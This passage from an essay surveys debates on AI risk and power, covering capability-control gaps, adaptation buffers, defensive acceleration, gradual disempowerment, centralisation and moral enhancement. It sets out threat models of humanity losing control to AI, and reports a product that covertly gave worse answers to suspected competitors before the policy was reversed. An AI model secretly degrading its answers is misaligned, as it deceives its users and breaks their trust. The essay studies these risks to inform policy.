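*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) expresses the general point as a gap, *G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*). Here *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) is what AI can do at time *t* that has serious consequences, and *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*) is the ability of developers, governments and other institutions to understand, limit and interrupt it. The gap widens when AI's capabilities grow faster than institutions' control over them, but a wider gap can still be safe if safeguards had a margin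 to spare, and even a constant gap can already be dangerous. Nobody has a common unit for the two quantities, so the formula cannot measure how far behind institutions are. It does show why evidence that AI is improving faster than government doesn't prove that government has failed.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor say now

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July 2026 talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) argued that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that speed up the next round. He took that possibility seriously but doubted that any single laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He also acknowledged that the pressure to adapt had reached programmers and AI researchers first.

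Four months later, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace and see institutions as a source of stability. But they now say adapting to advanced AI will take "dramatic institutional change", and call resilience the most neglected of the available defences.

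Their example is medicine. AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials take years, and people who doubt AI's promise often end the discussion there. Kapoor and colleagues ask whether regulators could make testing faster and more efficient. They also criticise bans on legal advice from AI and resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. In 2025 they cited the slowness of institutions mainly as a reason to expect gradual change. They now want to fix it, although the original essay already criticised excessive caution in government agencies.

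The condition about recursive self-improvement matters because OpenAI is pursuing something like it. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) list an automated AI researcher among the company's three main goals. They think AI systems may be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Kapoor and colleagues have begun testing whether AI agents can do open-ended research, where answers can't be checked simply. Expert reviewers rejected the agents' first papers. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve, and they agree that progress has been rapid on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

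Narayanan and Kapoor offered several ways to prove them wrong. One would be for AI to spread through high-stakes work too fast for regulators to intervene in time. They also predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* describes these two predictions as already falsified or soon to be. If the forecasting prediction is wrong, that would weaken their view that humans are close to the limit of what is possible, but it would be little evidence of how fast a hospital changes. An error about persuasion would be more serious for institutions, since many defences depend on employees refusing to hand over a password or approve a payment.

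If attackers with AI devastated a country, that alone would not settle the argument about resilience, because the country might never have adopted the recommended defences. The attack would be much stronger evidence against resilience if the country had had years of warning and used them well.

### Avoiding, defending against and remedying harm

The case for stronger defences holds even if AI spreads quickly. Bernardi and colleagues' idea of adaptation applies however far an AI ability has spread. They divide the path to harm into a dangerous use of AI, the initial harm if that use succeeds, and the wider damage that results. Avoidance makes the dangerous use less likely, defence makes it less likely to succeed, and remedy reduces the damage afterwards.

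Their example of terrorists who use AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, illustrates the stages. Such attacks are possible without AI, since state-level attackers have already cut power to Ukrainian cities. A terrorist group might be more willing than a government to carry one out because it has less reason to fear retaliation.

| Stage | What it tries to change | Measures for a power grid |
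|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Whether the group attacks | International agreements to track and prosecute attackers; better detection of intruders |
| Defence | Whether the attack cuts the power | AI that finds and repairs flaws; networks through which operators share warnings |
| Remedy | How much harm the power cut does | Backup power for hospitals; drills for restarting the grid; compensation |

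Because the effects of each stage multiply, modest improvements at every stage can together remove most of the harm. In a simple illustration, average yearly harm is the number of attacks, times the chance that each succeeds, times the damage from each success. If 40 attacks a year each have a one-in-ten chance of causing a five-day blackout, the yearly average is four blackouts and 20 days without power. If better policing halves the number of attacks, better software halves their chance of success and better planning halves the length of each blackout, the total falls by seven-eighths, to two and a half days.

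A single kind of defence against a few malicious individuals might have to stop 99.97 per cent of attempts. Three stages that worked independently could cut expected harm by the same proportion if each removed about 93 per cent of what reached it. That is still very demanding, but no single institution would have to be almost perfect.

But the stages may not be independent. A power cut can also disable the phones that repair crews need, and Sienicki and Sienicki note that the same institutions and infrastructure may support both prevention and recovery. Remedy is also much less effective for some harms than for others. Engineers can restart a grid, but once a deadly epidemic has spread widely, a government can only limit further deaths. Protection against such harms therefore depends almost entirely on avoidance and defence.

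Bernardi and colleagues think society will adapt to AI only if somebody identifies each risk, chooses a response, puts it into practice and checks whether it works, then starts again as the technology changes. Speed limits and safety campaigns eventually helped reduce pedestrian deaths in Britain, but society took decades to act on smoking after its harms were widely known. Bernardi and colleagues worry that AI may create problems faster than institutions can carry out solutions, and that some of the damage could be permanent.

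They still think controls on AI models are not enough on their own. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule that covered every model above a fixed level of ability would apply to smaller and smaller developers, perhaps eventually private citizens. Removing dangerous knowledge, such as virology, from a model also makes it less useful to students and to scientists who fight disease.

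### OpenAI's case for wide access

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, makes a more political argument for spreading AI widely. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, says that a small handful of companies could hold power by controlling superintelligence, or people could hold it in a decentralised way, and he prefers the latter. The essay lists five principles:

- Democratisation: OpenAI will resist the concentration of power, and democratic processes should settle key decisions about AI, which AI companies should not make alone.
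- Empowerment: users should have as much freedom as OpenAI can reasonably allow.
- Universal prosperity: cheap AI, and perhaps new economic models, should spread the gains.
- Resilience: OpenAI will work with governments, other companies and society on risks that no laboratory can solve alone.
- Adaptability: the company will change its position as it learns, and explain when and why.

Altman illustrates the need for resilience with a highly capable model that makes it easier to create a new pathogen. Society would then need countermeasures that work against any pathogen. As models get better at cyberattacks, he wants people to use them quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure.

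Altman allows that the principles can conflict. He can imagine periods when OpenAI would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience". For instance, the company might restrict what users can do with a model until defences against its misuse are ready. Altman does not say what evidence would trigger such a period, or who outside OpenAI would have to agree. This omission fits poorly with the first principle, since how much power the public may have is surely a key decision about AI.

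In June 2026, Altman and Pachocki went further and proposed an international organisation that could help the world slow the development of the most advanced AI "when needed", so that resilience, safety and alignment (making AI act as people intend) could keep pace. They also argued that widely shared power has made societies more resilient throughout history. They compared AI to the car, which became broadly beneficial once societies had introduced seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests.

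Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the car is less reassuring than they intend. They point out that in the early decades of motoring, people did not consider safety the manufacturer's responsibility. Societies could correct that mistake because each crash killed only a few people. Wide access followed by gradual correction works for harms of that size, but not for a single release of a disease that kills millions.

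Altman cites GPT-2, an early language model that OpenAI hesitated to publish in full in 2019, to support gradual release. He now calls the worry about publishing it "misplaced", but says it led OpenAI to release models step by step and learn from their use. One false alarm about a weak model is little evidence of how dangerous a strong one would be. OpenAI also sells access to AI, so a policy of giving it to everyone suits the company's business as well as its principles.

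### Defensive acceleration and adaptation buffers

In 2023, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a more selective approach called defensive acceleration, or "d/acc". It means speeding up technologies that make protection easier than attack, especially those that don't give a central authority more control. For example, cleaner indoor air makes it harder for any airborne disease to spread, and nobody has to monitor people. Buterin's approach is therefore a direct alternative to the surveillance in Bostrom's Panopticon.

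It is hard to tell in advance which technologies favour defence. Air filters clearly do, but an AI system that finds software flaws is equally useful for repairing them and for exploiting them, so the outcome depends on who uses it first. Bernardi and colleagues, who cite Buterin, suggest that the most advanced systems could find and fix flaws faster than widely available ones can exploit them. In their proposal, governments would encourage AI companies to give defenders access to the most advanced systems.

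Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between an ability appearing in the most advanced AI and becoming cheap and widely available. She starts from the same fall in costs that makes lasting control of AI so hard. If an ability will eventually reach almost everybody, she argues, society should treat its first appearance as a warning and use the remaining time to prepare.

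Whether a buffer is long enough depends on how long the defence takes to prepare. Suppose an ability becomes widely available nine months after it first appears, and researchers take two months to recognise that it is dangerous. Defenders then have seven months to prepare, and society is exposed for any time they need beyond that. A software company that can issue a repair in one month has plenty of time. A hospital network that needs 18 months to replace its computers would be exposed for 11 months.

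AI companies can lengthen the buffer by releasing a model in stages, and governments can shorten *R* by preparing before the ability appears. Open-weight models trail the best ones by a few months, which is a short buffer for anything that involves buildings, equipment or new laws. A leak can end a buffer at once. Meta first gave its Llama model only to researchers who asked for it, and somebody put it online within a week.

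The argument for wide access and stronger defences would fail if a head start did not help defenders. If defenders regularly received and used the best models months before everyone else, but still suffered more damage each year once the same abilities became common, that would suggest that attackers gain more than defenders from the spread of AI. The case for restricting access would then be much stronger. The argument would also be weaker if head starts kept getting shorter while defenders needed as much time as before. The effort to repair software in 2026 is an early test of whether a head start helps. Biology needs a separate test because vaccines and air filters reach people far more slowly than software repairs reach computers.

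## The view that power will move away from individuals

Pessimists about malicious individuals and optimists about resilience both assume that AI gives individuals more power. A third group doubts that this gain will last. A person with a good AI model can do more than before, but a government with a million copies of it may no longer need that person as a worker, soldier or taxpayer. On this view, institutions might keep pace with individuals but lose their reasons to serve the public.

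### Why rulers have needed other people

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now leads a small OpenAI team called Strategic Futures, makes the political argument in *Introducing Intelligence Age* (Ball, 2026). In his account, a government needs soldiers and police to enforce its decisions, officials to carry them out, and money to pay them all, which it has raised by taxing what people earn and produce. Because all these people could refuse to cooperate, rulers had to bargain with them, and Ball sees the modern state as the product of that bargaining.

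Autonomous machines could replace soldiers and police, AI could run much of the bureaucracy, and data centres could supply the revenue that now comes from human work. The public might then have little or no bargaining power, even if elections continued. Ball borrows the phrase "parchment barriers" from James Madison, one of the framers of the American constitution, who doubted that such written limits would restrain people who wanted power.

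*Liberty by Design*, which makes a similar case about automated institutions, points out that employees sometimes refuse unethical work or report it to the public, and that most soldiers would never fire on civilians. Soldiers have done so many times, so this safeguard was never dependable. But a general planning a coup can't be sure which units will obey, and that uncertainty is a deterrent that would disappear if reliable machines replaced the soldiers.

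Oil states offer some evidence for Ball's argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) cites research on "rentier states", whose governments rely mainly on income such as oil money. These governments can buy the loyalty of elites and the army, and citizens who pay little tax take less part in politics. Norway is an exception. It was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that established institutions can survive a change in the source of government revenue. Norway still needs human soldiers and officials, though, so its example tests only part of the argument.

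Being needed does not guarantee power. Peasants in eastern Europe were needed after the Black Death but still had little power. Retired people, by contrast, do little paid work, but governments court them because they vote. Labour is therefore only one source of bargaining power, though it matters most when the others fail. A general strike or a mutiny could still stop a government that ignored an election, and automation would weaken both.

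Ball wants power to be balanced, not spread as widely as possible. He admires the American founders for setting ambitious people and organisations against one another so that none could dominate. He thinks the balance is wrong if any malicious person can easily harm millions, or if one company or a few control the economy. He wants individuals to keep broad access to AI, with narrow collective action against the gravest risks.

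### The silent consensus

Ball's *The Silent Consensus* (2026), a November essay adapted from a Harvard lecture, discusses AI's possible longer-term effects. He told the Harvard audience that the AI industry has largely accepted a future in which AI surpasses people and increasingly runs companies and governments, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). He said people in the industry expect this future because they think it is inevitable, whether or not they think it is good. Ball rejects what he calls "the forfeiture of human primacy" and wants people to use AI to expand their own abilities.

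Ball's evidence is the labour market. He thinks a believer in the consensus who had heard today's AI described five or ten years ago would have predicted far more joblessness than there is now. He admitted he could be wrong. If autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, he said, "many foundational tenets of liberalism" might have to go.

It is unclear how widely people in the industry hold this view. *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* (Lovely, 2026) quotes a November report by the news site Axios, based on unnamed sources, that top AI executives were opposing a view common inside Anthropic, that humanity should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will to AI, and said legitimate democratic processes should govern it. Even a minority view could matter if the people who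 hold it build the systems and see no point in looking for alternatives.

### How influence could drain away without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues explain how people could lose control gradually, as in Bernardi and colleagues' scenario, even if no AI system rebelled and nobody planned a coup.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that large social systems serve people fairly well for two reasons. People steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on human work and thought, so a government or economy that fails to meet people's basic needs eventually collapses. They think this dependence may matter more than deliberate steering, and that people overlook it because every society has had it.

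| System | How it depends on people | What could weaken that dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People do the work and buy most of what it produces | AI does the work, so households earn and spend a smaller share |
| State | People pay taxes, staff the security forces and apply the law | The state taxes AI profits and automates policing, the army and legal work |
| Culture | Ideas spread through people, and those that ruin their hosts tend to die out | AI systems create, select and pass on ideas |

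The economy depends heavily on ordinary people as workers and consumers. Pay for labour has been about 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. If workers' share fell towards zero without redistribution, companies would have much less reason to make what ordinary people want.

Economic power can shape the state and public opinion, which might otherwise correct the economy. Suppose a company replaces its staff with AI and makes larger profits. It spends some of the money on lobbying against limits on automation and some on advertising that makes customers more comfortable with AI. If both efforts work, it can automate more and earn more. Tobacco companies spent decades using their money to influence both policy and attitudes in this way.

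Attempts to fix one system can also weaken another. A government might tax AI profits and pay everybody an income. This would keep people fed, but they would depend on a government that no longer depended on them for money. Kulveit and colleagues call this "shifting the burden", because people would then benefit from the economy only if the state continued to serve their interests.

They argue that competition would keep people from simply stopping. A company that insists on human oversight may lose to one that doesn't, and a state that keeps people in its army may fear a rival that has automated its own. Each can see the danger and still have a reason to continue. This is a real difficulty, but governments have sometimes limited competition of this kind. Laws against child labour, for example, bind all employers, so a company doesn't lose to domestic rivals by obeying them.

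The argument also depends on AI outperforming people at nearly everything. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, lists uninterrupted technological progress among their shared assumptions. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), doubt that AI will replace human institutions. They compare it to markets and bureaucracies, which also simplify a complicated world so that millions of people can coordinate, and have often treated individuals with indifference. They expect AI to solve some problems, worsen others and create new ones.

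Farrell and Shalizi also argue that statistical models perform worse in rare or new situations, which would leave important work for people. The claim fits mathematics poorly. *Would I Press the AI Button?* (Fondacaro, 2026) recounts an example from the columnist Ezra Klein, in which OpenAI's systems solved the central problems of his mathematician father's field in an afternoon. The claim may hold better for a caseworker visiting a troubled family, because the relevant facts are not written down.

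Employment figures cannot yet show which view is right. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise at first, because people are still needed for the remaining tasks, and then collapse before automation is complete. Low unemployment is therefore consistent with both Ball's hope and their fear. This also makes their theory hard to refute, since any good news can be attributed to the early phase. They suggest better measures, including AI's share of economic output, the amount AI systems spend without supervision, and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. If AI became far more capable and these measures stayed low for years, the theory would seem much less plausible.

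### Why decisions may move to headquarters

Economists have a separate reason to expect power to move towards the centre. In 1945 Friedrich Hayek argued that central planning fails because the knowledge it requires is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows which customers love peppermint ice cream, and a haulier knows which lorry is half empty. Much of this knowledge changes quickly or is hard to put into words, so Hayek concluded that the people who have it should make the decisions.

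Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (2025) that AI weakens both obstacles to central control. It can turn local knowledge into data that a headquarters can copy, and it can process far more of that data than any group of managers can.

They use a model of property rights that can be applied to a chain of cafés. Contracts can't cover every situation, so whoever owns a café decides what happens in the cases the contract leaves out. A local manager who owns her café has a strong reason to learn the neighbourhood's tastes, because she keeps some of the benefit even if her deal with the chain collapses. If the headquarters owns all the cafés, it can coordinate them better, but the manager has less reason to learn those tastes.

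Let *λ* be the number of times more valuable the manager's effort becomes when the headquarters coordinates the cafés. Let *α*, between 0 and 1, be the share of the effort's uncoordinated value that she could obtain alone. If only she can hold the local knowledge, the model favours letting her own the café. Once the headquarters can acquire that knowledge, a chain with two managers is certain to produce more value under central ownership if

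*λ* > 1 + 3*α*.

With an *α* of 0.2, coordination would have to make her effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

A headquarters may be unable to keep track of every café. If it can handle only *K* out of *N* similar cafés, the condition becomes

*λ* > (*N*/*K*) × (1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1)).

With ten cafés and the same *α*, if headquarters can handle only two cafés, central ownership is certain to be better when *λ* is above 6.2. If AI lets headquarters handle all ten, that threshold falls to about 1.24. Central ownership can still be better below these thresholds, but it is not certain to be.

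Retail moved in this direction long before today's AI. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, call in extra staff and give away samples. Walmart began linking its stores to its headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers chose what each store sold. Between 1977 and 2007, single-shop retailers' share of American retail sales and employment fell from about half to a third. These examples show that information technology can support central control, though the decline of small shops had other causes too.

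Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge several forces in the other direction. Local people may handle rare cases better, and a quick local decision may beat a coordinated one when conditions change fast. Competition law can block mergers, privacy law can prevent companies from pooling data, and people may insist on a human judge or doctor. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect most of these exceptions to cover a shrinking share of the economy as AI improves.

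AI can also make a headquarters' knowledge available to people outside it. If a model gives an independent café owner the pricing and purchasing skills of a large chain, she has less reason to join one. The centre's advantage should therefore be greatest where activities depend heavily on one another, as a supermarket's deliveries do. A solo lawyer's cases barely affect one another, so AI could make the lawyer more independent.

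Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that central control of companies can become political power. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us*, Stanger (2026) thinks this is already happening, because a few private companies are setting the rules for systems through which citizens read, deliberate and decide.

### The narrow corridor

Power could also leave the state without reaching ordinary people. The economists Acemoglu and Robinson argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" in which the state and society are both strong and each keeps pace as the other grows stronger. The state must be able to enforce laws and stop powerful people from dominating their neighbours. Society, through voters, unions, newspapers and associations, must be able to stop the state from abusing that power.

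A country can leave the corridor on either side. The state may come to dominate society, which Acemoglu and Robinson call a despotic Leviathan, after the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for the state. Or the state may be too weak to govern, which they call an absent Leviathan. People may then be formally free but have nobody to protect them from gangs, clans or rich neighbours.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) argue in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* that AI could make the state either too powerful or too weak. Better surveillance and automated enforcement could make it despotic. If powerful AI spread quickly to companies and private groups, they might become too strong for the state to govern, and citizens might stop seeing the state as legitimate.

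Bullock and colleagues trace these dangers through three levels of government. At the lowest level, AI replaces officials' judgement in individual cases. An official who decides on a disability payment can notice that a rule produces a cruel result, while an automated system may apply the rule to everyone. At the next level, agencies change from hierarchies of officials into large technical systems, which could give more influence to the few people who design them. The third level is democratic feedback, or how citizens tell a government what they want. AI might help officials understand thousands of comments, or help a few interests imitate public opinion.

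Buying AI does not automatically make a state stronger. Bullock and colleagues cite a tax department whose AI system identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department followed up slowly and inconsistently because it had no clear process. Their recommendations include keeping meaningful human oversight, using technology that protects privacy, and giving citizens new ways to take part.

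One of the three, Samuel Hammond, had earlier written a weak-state scenario in the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023). In it, slow governments can no longer track a booming economy, tax revenue falls, and AI-assisted lawsuits overwhelm the courts. People turn to private arbitration, private schools and neighbourhoods with their own drones. After 2040, some individuals are as powerful as today's large corporations, and some corporations are as powerful as today's states. Hammond models the change on New York City's taxi trade. Taxis' share of trips fell from about 90 to 10 per cent in five years as passengers moved to ride-sharing apps, and private companies took over much of the city's role in setting rules.

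Hammond presented this scenario as informed speculation about what would happen if the American government barely adapted, and most of its dates are still years away. It shows how a few individuals could become extremely powerful while most people lose power. People who couldn't afford a secure neighbourhood would depend on public services that had got worse, and would have no vote in the company that ran the better ones.

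The corridor has no agreed measure, so nobody can calculate how close a country is to its edge. A country might also move towards both sides at once, if its state can monitor every benefit claimant but can't restrain its largest technology companies. The idea is still useful for judging a proposed reform, because it separates whether the reform helps the state govern from whether the public can still stop the state.

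### More ability, less power

People can become able to do more than before while losing influence relative to others. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Indigenous artists in North America, many of whom have better tools and wider audiences than their predecessors, though their cultures remain marginal within the states around them.

The same thing could happen to taxpayers. A hypothetical country collects 100 units of tax, 80 of them from wages. AI then makes the country much richer. Wages rise by half while the tax rates on them stay the same, and revenue from taxes on AI companies grows even more.

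| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tax from wages | 80 | 120 |
| Tax from other sources, mainly AI companies after the change | 20 | 480 |
| Total | 100 | 600 |
| Revenue lost if half of the wage tax disappears | 40 per cent | 10 per cent |

Workers are 50 per cent richer, and if half of them refuse to pay, the government now loses 60 units instead of 40. But 60 units is only a tenth of its revenue, so it can bear the loss much more easily than before, when such a refusal might have forced it to negotiate.

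How much relative power matters depends on what a person is trying to do. A patient benefits from a better diagnosis even if the hospital's owner has gained a thousand times more. Klein fears that AI "promises inferiority as a condition of prosperity", and Fondacaro replies that most people already live among others who understand things they do not. That is a reasonable answer to concerns about status and understanding, but not to concerns about political bargaining, where the outcome depends on what each side can do to the other.

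Claims lie somewhere in between. If a council must answer every objection, a resident with AI can force even a powerful council to spend time on replies, unless it can answer a thousand objections automatically. Even then, the resident may still win on the merits. Lawsuits between private parties depend more on relative strength, since a company may be able to afford far more AI work than its opponent.

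A person's ability to cause destruction depends mostly on their absolute power, rather than their power relative to the government. Someone who can release a deadly disease remains dangerous even if the government has an army of drones. Ball's argument about bargaining power is therefore compatible with Amodei's fear of malicious loners. People could have less peaceful influence over their government while a few became more able to kill. A government facing that threat would also have a reason, or an excuse, to take more control.

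### Whether cheap and open models could spread power

Altman's case for wide access assumes that giving people capable AI can keep power decentralised. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, gives a historical parallel in *All Watched Over* (Windows on Theory, 2026). In the 1960s, computers were huge machines from companies such as IBM, and many people on the left saw them as part of the military establishment. Hobbyists in California wanted small, cheap machines that individuals could control, and their movement led to the Apple II and the personal computer.

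Barak concedes that AI is currently moving towards centralisation, because developers make it more capable by using more computing power in ever larger data centres. He worries that concentration could be the "default path", but thinks people, institutions and legislators can choose to give up some efficiency or safety for autonomy. He also doubts that a society can centralise AI now for safety and spread the power later.

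Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, finds a closer parallel in the internet. Telecommunications and computing companies had strong incentives to close it, but engineers such as Vint Cerf and Tim Berners-Lee designed systems on which anyone could build. Konwinski argues that if people can reach AI only through a few companies, those companies set the terms. In 2026 Anthropic adopted a policy under which its product could give worse answers to users who appeared to be training competing models, without telling them. It reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its own to make.

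Open-weight models partly address this objection, since a company can't secretly weaken a copy that somebody else runs. If open-weight models stay close behind the best models, controlling the newest model will give a company only a temporary lead in ability.

Even when everyone has access to the same model, those with more money can use it more. Suppose running one agent costs a dollar an hour. A person with $100 can buy 100 hours of work, and a company with $100 million can buy 100 million hours. Falling prices help both but leave the ratio unchanged. The person gains relative power only where extra hours stop helping the company, as they might in a legal dispute with one clear answer.

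The ability to train new models is even more unequal. Konwinski puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions of dollars and says universities can hardly use the best systems, let alone build them. He proposes a shared research organisation funded by public and philanthropic money, with large computers and scientists from many institutions. He accepts that its budget would not match those of the largest companies, but hopes this would push it towards ideas they had missed.

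Cheap models weaken Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument more than they weaken Ball's. They can give a small business knowledge that only a large company used to have, and help citizens organise, investigate officials and challenge decisions. But they can't make a government need its citizens' labour again. A person with an excellent open-weight model might win a case against the state, but would still need someone with the power to enforce the judgment.

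## The view that human moral and social limits are the main danger

Dean Ball and Kulveit et al. ask who will hold power once AI can do most work. A fourth group worries more about what people will do with that power, whoever holds it. They think that AI does roughly what its users ask, and that the harm comes from what users ask for and how badly they cooperate with each other.

Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) treats catastrophic misuse as one of several kinds of bad outcome that could happen together. People who hold the fourth view can accept that, but they think human failings account for most of the danger, so most of it would remain even if AI were perfectly obedient.

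### Moral limits and social limits

Moral limits are limits on what people want or care about. They include malice, but weak concern for strangers and future people is far more common, as is insensitivity to how many people are suffering. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu observe in *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement* (2017) that one suffering person can arouse as much sympathy as a crowd. They also note that only a few rich democracies have met the United Nations target of giving 0.7 per cent of national income to reduce global inequality.

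Social limits are failures of cooperation, which can prevent an outcome that everyone involved would prefer. Suppose two AI companies are each deciding whether to test a new model for another six months or release it now. Each number measures how good an outcome is for one company.

| | B tests | B releases now |
|---|---|---|
| A tests | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| A releases now | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

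Whatever B does, A gains one unit by releasing now. B is in the same position, so even without malice, both companies release now and get 2 units each instead of the 3 they would have got by both waiting.

Better morals could solve this. If A valued each unit of B's gain at more than half a unit of its own, A would choose to test, and so would B if it valued A's gain the same way. An institution could get the same result from two companies that care only about themselves by fining either one more than one unit for releasing an untested model.

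The remedy is different when the problem is distrust. If releasing alone were worth 2.5 instead of 4, each company would want to test as long as the other did. But A would test only if it were more than two-thirds sure that B was testing, because testing alone is the worst outcome. An inspector whom both companies believed might then be enough to get both to test, without a fine.

*Why we can't align AI until we align ourselves*, an essay building on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's work, argues that races, incentives and harms that fall on outsiders make it almost certain that somebody will deploy unsafe AI. Social limits could therefore cause loss of control as well as misuse. Butterick, in *Extinction-level capitalism*, thinks AI could corrode liberal democracy just by amplifying existing trends such as the concentration of capital, even without a malicious user or a malfunction.

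### The case for moral enhancement

Persson and Savulescu made the fullest philosophical case about moral limits in *Unfit for the Future* (2012), well before today's AI. Their argument starts from the claim that it is easier to harm people than to help them. As they put it in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011), most drivers could kill several people on any day by steering into a crowd. Few will ever have the chance to save as many, because a rescuer can act only when people are already in danger.

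A life also depends on countless conditions, so someone can end it by removing one of them but must secure all of them to preserve it. Persson and Savulescu call the most extreme harm Ultimate Harm, which means making worthwhile life on Earth impossible for ever. Nobody could do an equally great good, since nobody can guarantee that worthwhile life will continue for ever.

The second step in the argument is that, for most of their history, humans lived in groups small enough for everyone to know each other, and their tools affected only their immediate surroundings. Altruism evolved because it helped these groups compete with others. People therefore care a great deal about family and friends, much less about strangers, and more about next week than the next century. They also tend to feel less responsible for harm they allow than for harm they cause.

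Technology then enabled these same people to destroy much more. In the mid-twentieth century, a few states acquired enough nuclear weapons to destroy the world. Persson and Savulescu expected perhaps millions of people to gain such power this century through biological weapons, nanotechnology, AI or cyberterrorism. Like Amodei, they worry about the few who would want to use that power, but they also blame ordinary people, whose indifference to strangers and the future slows action on poverty and climate change.

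They conclude that humanity needs moral enhancement, by which they mean a stronger motivation to do what is right. They think moral education has achieved far less than technology since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates. They therefore argue that scientists should also look for drugs, genetic changes or other biological means of strengthening altruism and the sense of justice. As evidence that these traits are partly biological, they cite research finding that identical twins have a similar sense of justice.

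Persson and Savulescu admit that such methods are not imminent and may arrive too late. By 2017 they were calling their proposal "cautious". They said biological methods would probably be one indispensable means among several, though not necessarily the most important.

### Freedom, and who enhances whom

The philosopher John Harris rejects the first step. *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (Harris, 2010) gives the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who helped stop a bomber on a flight carrying 290 people in 2009. Schuringa helped protect about nine times as many people as a gunman killed at Virginia Tech in 2007, in a similar amount of time. Politicians can also vote within minutes to fund vaccines that save millions.

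Persson and Savulescu reply that chances like Schuringa's are very rare. The campaign that eradicated smallpox took ten years and had to reach every country, while a deliberate release could start a global epidemic much faster. Their argument is stronger as far as individuals are concerned, because helping on a large scale nearly always takes an institution and destroying on that scale may not. The vote for vaccines saves lives only because factories, clinics and health workers carry it out.

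Harris's argument about incompetence is stronger. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that a global village will have global village idiots. A kinder person can still make a catastrophic mistake, and an obedient AI will carry out careless instructions as well as wicked ones. Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence is a danger, and they claim only that moral enhancement is necessary, not sufficient.

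Harris's best-known objection to moral enhancement is that it threatens freedom. He borrows a phrase from Milton's *Paradise Lost*, in which God makes humans able to stand "though free to fall". Harris argues that there is no virtue in doing what one must, and says he would not wish to give up freedom for survival. Persson and Savulescu answer that an enhanced person would refuse to kill for the same reasons a decent person does today.

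To test the objection, Persson and Savulescu imagined a "God Machine", a computer that monitors every mind and intervenes only when somebody is about to decide on an act such as murder, torture or rape. It then changes the person's mind without them noticing. In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they compare people who never want to commit such acts to somebody who chooses to stay in a room without knowing that the door is locked. That person stays freely. People who do want to commit such acts would lose some freedom, but they think the victims' lives matter far more than that freedom.

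The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks this debate misses the political problem of the power that people who do the enhancing have over the people they enhance. In *Better Living Through Chemistry?*, Sparrow (2013) uses an example from Philip Pettit's work on freedom, in which a slave has a benevolent master who never interferes. The slave is still not free, because the master could interfere at any time. A machine that can remove a murderous intention could also remove a rebellious one. Sparrow also contrasts education, in which a teacher owes the pupil reasons that the pupil may one day dispute, with drugs, which work without persuading anybody.

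Persson and Savulescu suggest that an elected assembly could regularly review the God Machine. Under their proposal, the machine would still stop members who tried to permit the killing or torture of innocent people. This gives Harris the democratic review he asked for but strengthens Sparrow's objection, because the machine would control its own supervisors.

Sparrow also questions why people who can't be trusted with the technologies they already have should be trusted with one that alters motives. An authoritarian government would probably find it easier to make its citizens docile than to make them good. Using moral enhancement safely would require strong democratic institutions, which might make it unnecessary. In *Moral Enhancement Won't Work*, Andersson (2014) similarly argues that the moral deficiencies that make the proposal seem desirable also cause it to fail.

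Biological moral enhancement is also less promising than its philosophical advocates assume. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* argues that brain stimulation affects specific capacities, not morality as a whole, and sometimes in the wrong direction. More empathy might make people kinder to their own group and harsher towards outsiders. *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* warns that enhancement could make some malicious people more dangerous. Under the definition Persson and Savulescu use, enhancement would strengthen people's motivation to do what they *think* is just, and some terrorists think mass killing is just. Stronger sympathy for the victims might restrain such people, but a drug would have to increase sympathy and motivation in the right proportion.

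### Whether institutions can do the work instead

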